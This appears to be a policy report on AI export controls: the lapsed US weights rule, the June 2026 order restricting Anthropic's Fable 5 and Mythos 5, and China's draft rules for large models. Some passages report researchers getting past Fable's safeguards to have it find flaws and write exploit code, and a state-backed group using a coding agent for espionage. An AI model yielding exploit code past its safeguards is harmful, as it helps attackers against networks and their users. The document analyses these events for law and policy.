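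The control was most useful when a company wanted to move weights abroad, for example to serve customers from a data centre in the Gulf, because the storage conditions would have made theft harder there. But 4E091 was an indirect way to raise security standards. Governments could require the same precautions directly, which would also cover weights stored in the United States, where an export rule has little force. The control could not keep dangerous models from the public, because it allowed anyone to publish them.

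### American policy on publishing weights

BIS explained why it chose not to restrict publication as well. It expected small research groups to use open models to study safety and build defences against cyberattacks, and it noted that small companies had used them to make many of the leading translation programs. Officials also thought the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones.

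The decision followed a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency whose request for comments had prompted the warnings about the First Amendment. The report recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models and prepare to act, but not restrict the models yet. BIS likewise said it would keep monitoring the risks. Under Biden, officials could therefore have withdrawn the freedom to publish weights if they had found evidence of greater danger.

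The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to encourage open-source and open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards and the administration wanted those standards to be American. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 export rule includes no restrictions on publication.

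### Eighteen months without enforcement

The regulation remained in place after the May 2025 announcement. Commerce said it would formally repeal the rule and issue a replacement later, and it told its officials not to enforce the existing rule in the meantime.

BIS sent the replacement, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An official agenda from 2025 had said the project would repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule and put a simpler framework for exporting American AI in its place.

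By then Senator Elizabeth Warren had challenged the way Commerce had suspended the rule. Commerce had announced the suspension in a press release, which it did not treat as a rule. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Warren asked the head of GAO, the audit office of Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 required Commerce to send it to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it took effect, and Congress would then have 60 days to reject it using special procedures.

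Commerce argued that it had only begun repealing the Diffusion Rule and that telling staff not to enforce a regulation was an internal matter. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), published on 12 May, GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not final and was too early to review. But it disagreed that the instruction not to enforce was internal, because the instruction applied to every company the Diffusion Rule covered and removed real obligations, including the need for authorisation to export model weights. The instruction was also not a draft. It took effect at once, and Commerce had not asked for comments on it. GAO concluded that the announcement was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress.

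The decision confirmed that 4E091 was still the law, a year after officials had begun to act as if it were not, but it did not require Commerce to enforce anything. A company that exported covered weights during that year had only the department's word that it would not be penalised. Pillsbury advised that companies would have to weigh the risk themselves.

BIS ended the uncertainty with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The interim rule removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. It also tightened controls on data centres that give Chinese companies remote use of advanced chips. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the interim rule.

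### What American law still reaches

Even without the entry, unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, like other unlisted technology and software. Companies can send them to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed destinations such as Iran or North Korea, or to foreign companies on the government's blacklists. They also need a licence if they know that the recipient will use the model for certain purposes, such as developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These rules apply to small models as well as large ones.

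BIS can also impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

The government can also attach conditions to chip sales, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in January 2026 when it relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. According to the Federal Register, the recipient must check its customers' identities and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The rule reportedly also forbids cloud companies that receive the chips from transferring model weights trained on them, although the exact scope of that condition is uncertain. Such a condition would bind a company because it had accepted chips under an American licence, and would not make weights a listed item again. It could therefore restrict weights trained in China that American officials would otherwise have little power over, but only while the company wanted to keep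 its supply of American chips or avoid penalties.

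## The June 2026 order on access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, while the control on weights was not being enforced, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models' weights had never left the company's control. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had decided whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

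### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

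Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would not confirm this when a House committee asked him in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

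Anthropic received the order, an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to provide it to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

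Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that it removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown noted that the letter made no such exemption for Fable. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

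Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests during ordinary programming more often.

Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 more slowly than to Fable 5. It began with a set of American organisations and said it was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners at home and abroad. A July article in the National Law Review described Mythos as still limited to approved US institutions. Commerce had dropped the licence requirement by then, so the limit presumably came from Anthropic's own vetting and its understanding with officials. Commerce is not known to have reimposed the requirement on either model since.

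### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

Anthropic could obey within hours because the weights were on computers that it or its cloud partners ran, and nobody could use the models once those computers stopped answering requests. To recall published weights, a government would have to find every copy, including those on private drives abroad, as with the Liberator pistol files. Even the Anthropic order could only stop future use, and users kept any dangerous answers they had already obtained from Fable.

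Anthropic could not apply the order as written because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but the order covered a Canadian in Chicago and not an American in Toronto. A credit card does not show citizenship either, and the order exempted permanent residents of the United States regardless of nationality. Many people also use Anthropic's models through another company's product, so Anthropic may know the company but not the individual user.

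Cloud providers had little reason to collect this information, since BIS had told them in 2009 that they did not have to ask about it. HSF Kramer reported that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. A company that routinely collected this data could obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers, but hundreds of millions of people might have to show identity documents to use a chatbot.

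### The two legal grounds

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter four days after Anthropic received it. Lutnick had relied on two provisions.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the statute that authorizes the EAR. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS can do this if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

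The military-intelligence provision had some factual support. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the agent's share of the tactical work at an estimated 80 to 90 per cent. Officials could reasonably worry about what such a group would do with a better model.

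But the provision applies to particular countries, and the order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the choice odd and pointed out that Lutnick had not identified any military-intelligence use that the models enabled. BIS had usually sent is-informed letters about a company's dealings with specified customers or countries. In April 2025, for example, it used one to require a licence for Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the method familiar but the order's breadth unprecedented.

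Both provisions also assume that there is an export to control. Neither makes the use of a model an export.

### Is using a model an export?

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, the law professor who had argued against a general right to publish weights, considered three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

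The weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. But Fable's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Users do receive the models' answers. Under the EAR, "technology" means, roughly, information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some software for cyberattacks is controlled, so an answer explaining how to build it might count as technology. Rozenshtein thought this argument plausible. It would not support the whole order, though, because the order cut off foreign users whatever they asked for, and most of what Fable produced had nothing to do with controlled items. Harvard Law Review also objected that Lutnick's letter restricted the models by name,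 without specifying any kind of answer or any controlled item the answers related to.

Access was the part of the order that affected nearly all of Anthropic's customers. BIS had considered several times whether remote use of computers and software was an export, and had generally concluded that it was not.

In its first opinion on the subject, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered a company that asked about renting out computing capacity over the internet, with customers running their own programs on the provider's machines. BIS concluded that this was a service outside the EAR because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about nationality. However, sending customers controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would be an export, and a provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly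 assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

A second opinion, from 2011, dealt with foreign IT staff at cloud providers. In a presentation to university officials, Burns (2013) summarised it as holding that employing them raised no export problem for the provider, because the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data. This reasoning is of limited help to Anthropic, because its engineers work with the company's own model.

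The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). Users abroad had access to all the features of the provider's software on an American server without downloading it. They sent in data and got processed data back, much as a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer. BIS found no export of software, even when the users were foreign government agencies and the program was restricted encryption software. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context". Commerce could cite that remark to argue that a model that writes working exploits exports technology in a way that an ordinary program does not.

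Advisory opinions apply to the facts the applicant describes, and BIS can change its position. But companies had relied on these three for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing after the third opinion, thought they showed how companies could sell software services abroad without export authorisation. BIS had also not restricted API access when it put the most advanced weights on the control list in January 2025. In June 2026 it did not publicly explain why it now treated access as an export.

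Harvard Law Review suggested that the government might rely on an argument about distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, access may eventually give it much of what the weights would. But BIS has said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from it. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so it is a better reason to limit suspicious bulk use than to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking one question.

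Anthropic might have invoked the publication exclusion, which Harvard Law Review considered a plausible defence. It looks weaker than the argument about access, because although millions of people could use Fable, nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could get a copy or pass one on.

Congress has considered a bill that would give BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate foreign remote access to controlled items, including both chips and software. The House passed it in January 2026. According to the consultancy TIMEWELL, versions of the bill have now passed the House twice and stalled in the Senate both times. TIMEWELL also notes that the bill would create a separate "remote access" category and leave the definition of an export unchanged.

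Critics of the order read the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have the power. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency claims. One chamber's vote is also weak evidence for a court of what an earlier Congress meant. The text of the regulations and BIS's own statements are better evidence, and they support the critics on ordinary customers. The government's position is stronger for employees who handle weights and for answers that contain controlled technical information.

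### Was the order justified?

The best argument for the order is that waiting risked harm that could not be undone. As Hoefer (2026) wrote in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, "you can't un-export a capability". If a foreign intelligence service uses Fable to find weaknesses in American networks, fixing the safeguards a month later does not get that information back. Suspending access for a few weeks is disruptive but reversible. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, described this reading as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

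Rozenshtein reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, also said the administration had first asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable.

In Anthropic's much less alarming account, the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and it exposed nothing special about the model. The company tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself during a dispute with the government, so the results deserve some caution. But if they are right, the order denied foreign users help they could easily get elsewhere.

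Hoefer thinks the disagreement is partly about what should trigger a control. Officials could restrict a model only when it gives an adversary something that other available models do not, or they could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, however many others have it. The first test would have favoured Anthropic if the company's results were correct. The second is easier to apply, because officials do not have to keep track of every other model, but it could cover most advanced models. Commerce never said which test it was using.

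Officials may also have issued the order because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer mentions a report to that effect, but it relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. A confirmed breach would have been a better reason to restrict Mythos than the Amazon finding was to restrict Fable.

Someone who accepts the danger can still object to restricting access by nationality. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a security team at a British hospital could not. Tighter safeguards apply to both, and the government eventually accepted them as the solution.

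The procedure also drew criticism from both parties. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published on Representative Liccardo's website, House members asked Commerce on 18 June whether it had tested other models, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order. Kessler later said that BIS had not sent the order to other departments for the review that licence applications receive, and that it did not have to. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. There is no public proof of that motive, but issuing the order as a private letter to one company does little to dispel the suspicion.

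### The lawsuit and the voluntary framework

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, and it relied on Fable to build its products. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quoted the company as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential".

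In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, Legion asked the court to set aside the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials". Congress has barred the President from restricting such materials under the main sanctions statute, but the Anthropic order relied on a different law, so Legion would have had to explain why the protection applied. It had not done so when it dropped the case after Commerce lifted the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue.

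The order also changed the meaning of a policy that President Trump had announced ten days earlier. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers of the most capable models can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Officials can then test the models for dangerous cyber abilities and help choose trusted partners for early access. The executive order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement.

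Anthropic had already shown Fable to the government before release, according to HSF Kramer, but this did not prevent the order. At the end of June, Anthropic promised earlier access to its models and safeguards, faster reports of serious bypasses and computing power for government research. OpenAI reportedly limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations at the administration's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's route. Developers can still decline to follow it, but they have to consider that BIS might stop their foreign sales at short notice.

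### Dependence on American models

Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a dispute they had no part in. At the G7 summit that month, French President Macron raised the matter at a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he warned that American AI companies and the economies that relied on them would suffer if the US government could cut off access overnight.

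*Who pulls the plug?*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, called dependence on a foreign supplier a single point of failure. Britain has announced a £500 million fund for domestic AI, but the firm thought no domestic model could compete with Fable or Mythos. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* predicted that officials in Brussels would see the shutdown as support for their plans to make Europe less dependent on foreign AI.

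Few countries can afford to build a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run them. Many national projects start from another developer's weights. National Law Review cites K2 Think in the United Arab Emirates and SEA-LION in Singapore, which both use models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

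The strongest commercial argument against access orders is that they give foreign customers a reason to choose open-weight models, and many of the best come from China. A downloaded model keeps working even if relations with its maker deteriorate. However, the shift to these models had begun well before June. By mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, at least partly because of their low prices. Nobody has shown how many customers switched because of the Anthropic order.

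Open models also remain weaker at some of the tasks that worried American officials. British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, attempt a simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had these abilities. A country that switches to open models may therefore give up less in daily use than the test suggests.

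Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access to American models, keep open-weight models running on their own computers as a reserve, and share the cost of larger projects with their neighbours. The reserve is safe from an American access order, but its quality depends on foreign developers continuing to publish new models. If China restricted new releases, other countries could keep the copies they had but would fall further behind each year.

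## China's draft export rules for large models, October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on the country's largest and most capable AI models. The proposal gave foreign companies that rely on Chinese open-weight models reason to worry. The ministries promised to keep open releases easy, but a developer would apparently need a licence, even if only an automatic one, before publishing a covered model for the first time. By contrast, the American rule of January 2025 let developers publish without seeking permission.

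### A draft list and a duty already in force

China has a catalogue of sensitive technologies, which MOFCOM has revised several times since 2001. Companies may not export the prohibited technologies and need a licence to export the restricted ones. They can export other technology freely but must file the contract with MOFCOM within 60 days of its taking effect, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

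The ministries' notice, Announcement 48, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest solar panels and biomedicine. The notice would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the export of the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The additions are still a draft, with no known reports of a final catalogue as of 3 December. Public comments closed on 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, still called the additions proposed. An article that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December also described a consultation draft, though the firm may have written it earlier.

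The notice also created a duty that took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue is in force, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies has to register with MOFCOM first. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists four triggers:

- transferring ownership of the technology to someone outside China, for example by selling the intellectual property;
- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
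- a change that puts technology in China under foreign ownership or control;
- anything else that MOFCOM specifies later.

The duty also covers exports that companies had begun but not finished by 16 October. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must tell officials the parties, destination, purpose and expected value of the export, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a Hong Kong news report.

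Registering is different from getting a licence. MOFCOM said in a question-and-answer statement published with the notice that it wanted to learn what companies planned to export and to guard against risks (full text in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). It did not mention a power to refuse a registration. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a similar interim duty, and thinks officials are collecting data to help them decide what to license.

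Within a week, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open release and overseas licensing, according to a social media account run by the state broadcaster. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) described this as approval, which may overstate it. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) noted that the state media account identified no model versions, destination countries or individual authorisations. Registration can evidently be quick, but that is weak evidence of how officials would handle a licence application once the catalogue is final.

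### Which models the draft covers

The most important entry for developers would restrict the "core technology" of certain large models, including their weights and key checkpoints, source code, architecture, and methods for training them or making them run faster. It is much broader than the American entry, which covered only weights. A Chinese developer could need a licence to send an unpublished training technique to a partner abroad, even if the weights never left China.

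The entry would apply to any model that meets any of three tests: it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train (which was also the American threshold), it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or it ranks in the global top ten when the developer exports it.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, meets the parameter test but probably not the computation test. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists it as one of only four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters. By the same estimates, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. ChinaTalk reported that no Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to have reached that threshold.

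A model this large can take relatively little computation to train if it uses a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the network into parts, and the model uses only a few of them for any given piece of text. Another of the four models is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active at a time. Under the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each piece of training text, training on 35 trillion pieces would take 6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹³), or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, the same training would take about 5 × 10²⁶.

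Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than their American competitors, so they have a strong reason to use this design. A test based only on computation would miss their best models. ChinaTalk considers the number of parameters a much better guide to the leading Chinese models, but notes that developers choose this number and could keep it just below 2 trillion. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and several others have models near or above 1 trillion.

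The top-ten test could cover a model that stays under both numerical limits. But it is vague, because the ministries would accept rankings from "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any. A model could qualify through its overall performance, its skill at a particular kind of task, its safety, its training efficiency or how often people use it. Rankings often disagree, and a cheap, popular model could qualify through use alone without being especially capable. A model can also drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones, and its developer might then no longer need a licence. The numerical limits would stay the same until officials changed them. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technology from the catalogue.

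The remaining AI entries include software for finding security flaws, tools for detecting faked media, chip designs, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation between Chinese and minority languages. Several have their own performance thresholds. The prohibitions include certain AI systems for generating malicious code and some AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks using other software) built for military, government or critical infrastructure systems.

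### Models controlled because of their training data

One entry in the draft would prohibit the export of large models that developers trained on China's core data and offer as a service. Another would require a licence for those trained on important data. Under Chinese law, "core data" is the most sensitive information, such as data bearing on national security or the lifelines of the economy. "Important data" is one grade below and covers information whose leak or alteration could endanger national security, the economy or public health.

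These entries do not depend on the three tests for core technology, so they could cover a model much smaller than K3. They could also apply when all the training data stays in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of a company that trains a model on important data and delivers only the weights to a foreign customer. China already restricts sending such data abroad. The new entries would extend control to what a model has learned from the data, which sometimes includes passages the model can reproduce.

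The important-data entry has two exceptions. The first applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The second applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, the data has not substantially improved core research abilities in the field concerned, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model's outputs do not reproduce the data.

For a model trained on 30 trillion pieces of text, 0.1 per cent would be 30 billion, if officials measure the share by counting these pieces. That is a lot of text, so the other conditions may matter more for large models. A developer usually adds specialist data to improve the model in that field, but it could lose the exception if the model improves too much.

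A model that qualifies for either exception could still need a licence because of its size, training computation or ranking. Developers rarely publish their training data, so foreign buyers would have trouble checking a model's status and would have to rely on what the developer told them.

### Taking one model abroad

The draft exempts AI technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. Moonshot has already published K3's weights, so the licence requirement would not apply to them, though it could still apply to K3's unpublished checkpoints and training code. The following example assumes that Moonshot had not yet released K3 when the final catalogue took effect.

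Moonshot could run K3 in China and sell access abroad through an API without an export licence. MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and the ministry says that serving customers through an API, app or website does not count as such a transfer. By contrast, the American order on Fable 5 stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights had not moved. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the exclusion would not automatically cover technical documents or model files that a developer sends with the service. MOFCOM described the exclusion only for restricted models, so it is unclear whether foreigners could use a prohibited model through an API.

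If Moonshot copied K3's weights to a data centre in Frankfurt to serve European customers faster, this would count as an export, even though Moonshot still held the weights and its customers still used an API. MOFCOM says a company could get an automatic licence when the risks are relatively controllable, for example if it uses its own cloud abroad. A company that rents servers from a foreign cloud provider might not qualify.

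If a Brazilian bank wanted to run K3 on its own computers to keep its records private, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to send the weights, even if it kept all the intellectual property. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, an exporter of restricted technology has to apply to local officials before it starts substantive negotiations, and the officials have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, the parties can negotiate and sign a contract. The exporter then applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days, and the contract cannot take effect until the licence arrives. The two official steps could take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations.

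Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) suggests that a foreign customer may find a contract for a hosted service easier to perform than one for the weights. The bank could also use a "lightweight" version on its employees' devices, which MOFCOM says is outside the control on large models. But MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight", so it is unclear whether a compressed copy of K3 would qualify.

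Moonshot could instead publish K3's weights for everyone, including the bank. MOFCOM proposes automatic licensing for open publication, so publishing the weights could be easier than giving them to one customer, as under the American rule.

### The first release of an open model

The exemption for public technology would not cover a model's first open release because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, the model is not already public at that point. The developer would therefore have to use the automatic licence for open release, but the ministries have not yet set out who qualifies or how to apply.

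MOFCOM says such exports could "basically" go ahead as soon as the company files. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* translates this as "upon registration". If the procedure is that simple, a developer would lose little more than the time spent filling in a form. But officials would know about an important release beforehand and could ask the developer to wait. They could also decide later that some models no longer qualified for automatic treatment, whereas under a complete exemption they would first have to change the rule.

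The current registration form suits a sale better than a public release. It asks for a recipient and an end user, and a developer posting weights online usually knows neither. ChinaTalk points out that the form also asks about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases or code shared between companies in the same group.

It is also unclear whether publishing inside China counts as an export. A developer could post a model on a Chinese website, argue that it was now public, and let foreigners download it without a licence. Officials could close this loophole by treating any website open to foreign users as an export route, as the US Commerce Department did with encryption programs in the 1990s. If they instead required a licence only for uploads to foreign sites such as Hugging Face, anyone abroad could still copy the weights from the Chinese site.

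The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that companies are treating open release as something to report. Neither company is on ChinaTalk's list of developers with models above 2 trillion parameters, and no released Chinese model was thought to pass the computation test. They may have registered because of the top-ten test or another entry, or to be safe. MiniMax said its registration covered some recently released models and some upcoming ones, according to *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, a report in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. Registering a published model seems unnecessary unless MiniMax was also licensing it to particular customers or doubted that the exemption applied.

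According to ChinaTalk, the draft gives developers a reason to publish large models quickly, because anything public before the final catalogue takes effect should be exempt. Some developers have instead become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot made their new models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, less able to help with cyberattacks.

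The draft may not have caused these changes. Tencent's chief AI scientist said models would soon be capable of real harm, which is a reason for caution whatever the export rules are. Another developer, Z.AI, carried out security reviews before publishing a model in August, two months before the announcement. Alibaba had kept some earlier large models closed, and it can make more money from a model that competitors cannot host.

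### Manus and changes of ownership

Technology can come under foreign control through an acquisition, even if nobody sends a file abroad. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent startup that began in China and moved to Singapore. MOFCOM reviewed the deal. China's state planning agency then led a security review, and Meta had to unwind the purchase.

Chinese officials had to use their investment powers to stop Meta from buying Manus. ChinaTalk interprets the third registration trigger, a change to foreign ownership or control, as a way to bring cases like this under export rules. For now, a company in that position has to register if its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk expects a similar sale to require an export licence once the catalogue is final, and says a company could not escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its legal home abroad.

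The last point is strongest if the technology is still in China, because the trigger refers to domestic technology. A startup that had already moved its code and engineers to Singapore could argue that it had no domestic technology left to sell. Officials could reply that the earlier move was itself an export. Since 16 October, a startup moving listed technology abroad has probably had to register if the move transfers ownership to a foreign company or licenses the technology for foreign use.

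Greenberg Traurig notes that buying a minority stake would not by itself require registration if neither ownership nor actual control changed. But the announcement does not define "actual controller" or explain what happens when a foreign holding company controls a Chinese business through contracts, a structure many technology firms use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks a foreign-owned subsidiary inside China might count as a foreign owner. If so, a sale to one could be an export even if all the code and staff stayed in Beijing.

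Chinese state media present these rules as a defence against foreign pressure. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that some American investment funds, facing US limits on investing in Chinese AI, told companies they had backed to leave China. It describes an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its whole team and technology to the United States.

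### Why China wants the controls

MOFCOM's main stated reason is security, because terrorists or criminals could use AI systems that write malicious code to attack power networks, military systems or government computers. The ministry also says it wants AI to remain under human control. It describes the revision as routine, says other large economies have similar controls, and denies that it is aimed at any country. It also promises to make exports easier for some cooperation with other members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

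Fear of misuse explains the prohibition on malicious-code technology well, but it is a weaker explanation for restricting K3 because of its size. A smaller model may be better at hacking than one with 2 trillion parameters. If officials mainly feared misuse of the weights, they would also be unlikely to offer automatic licences for open release.

ChinaTalk thinks the entry on core technology is mostly about protecting intellectual property. Developers of open-weight models usually keep their training code and methods secret, and a competitor would need these to build the next model. Officials can let foreigners use Chinese models while stopping companies from selling the knowledge behind them. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* also speak of preventing the loss of core technology. This reading is compatible with the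 official one, since President Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

Others see the draft as a source of bargaining power. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, argues that the United States has long used chips and chipmaking equipment to pressure China, and that China now has technologies of its own that others want. ChinaTalk likewise describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage because other countries depend on them. Most additions in recent years have concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by an American research centre, notes that the additions of July 2025 showed China was confident that it led the world in making lithium-ion batteries.

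The best precedent for the bargaining theory is from 2020. After President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business, China added algorithms to the catalogue. This gave Chinese officials a say in any sale that included the app's recommendation system.

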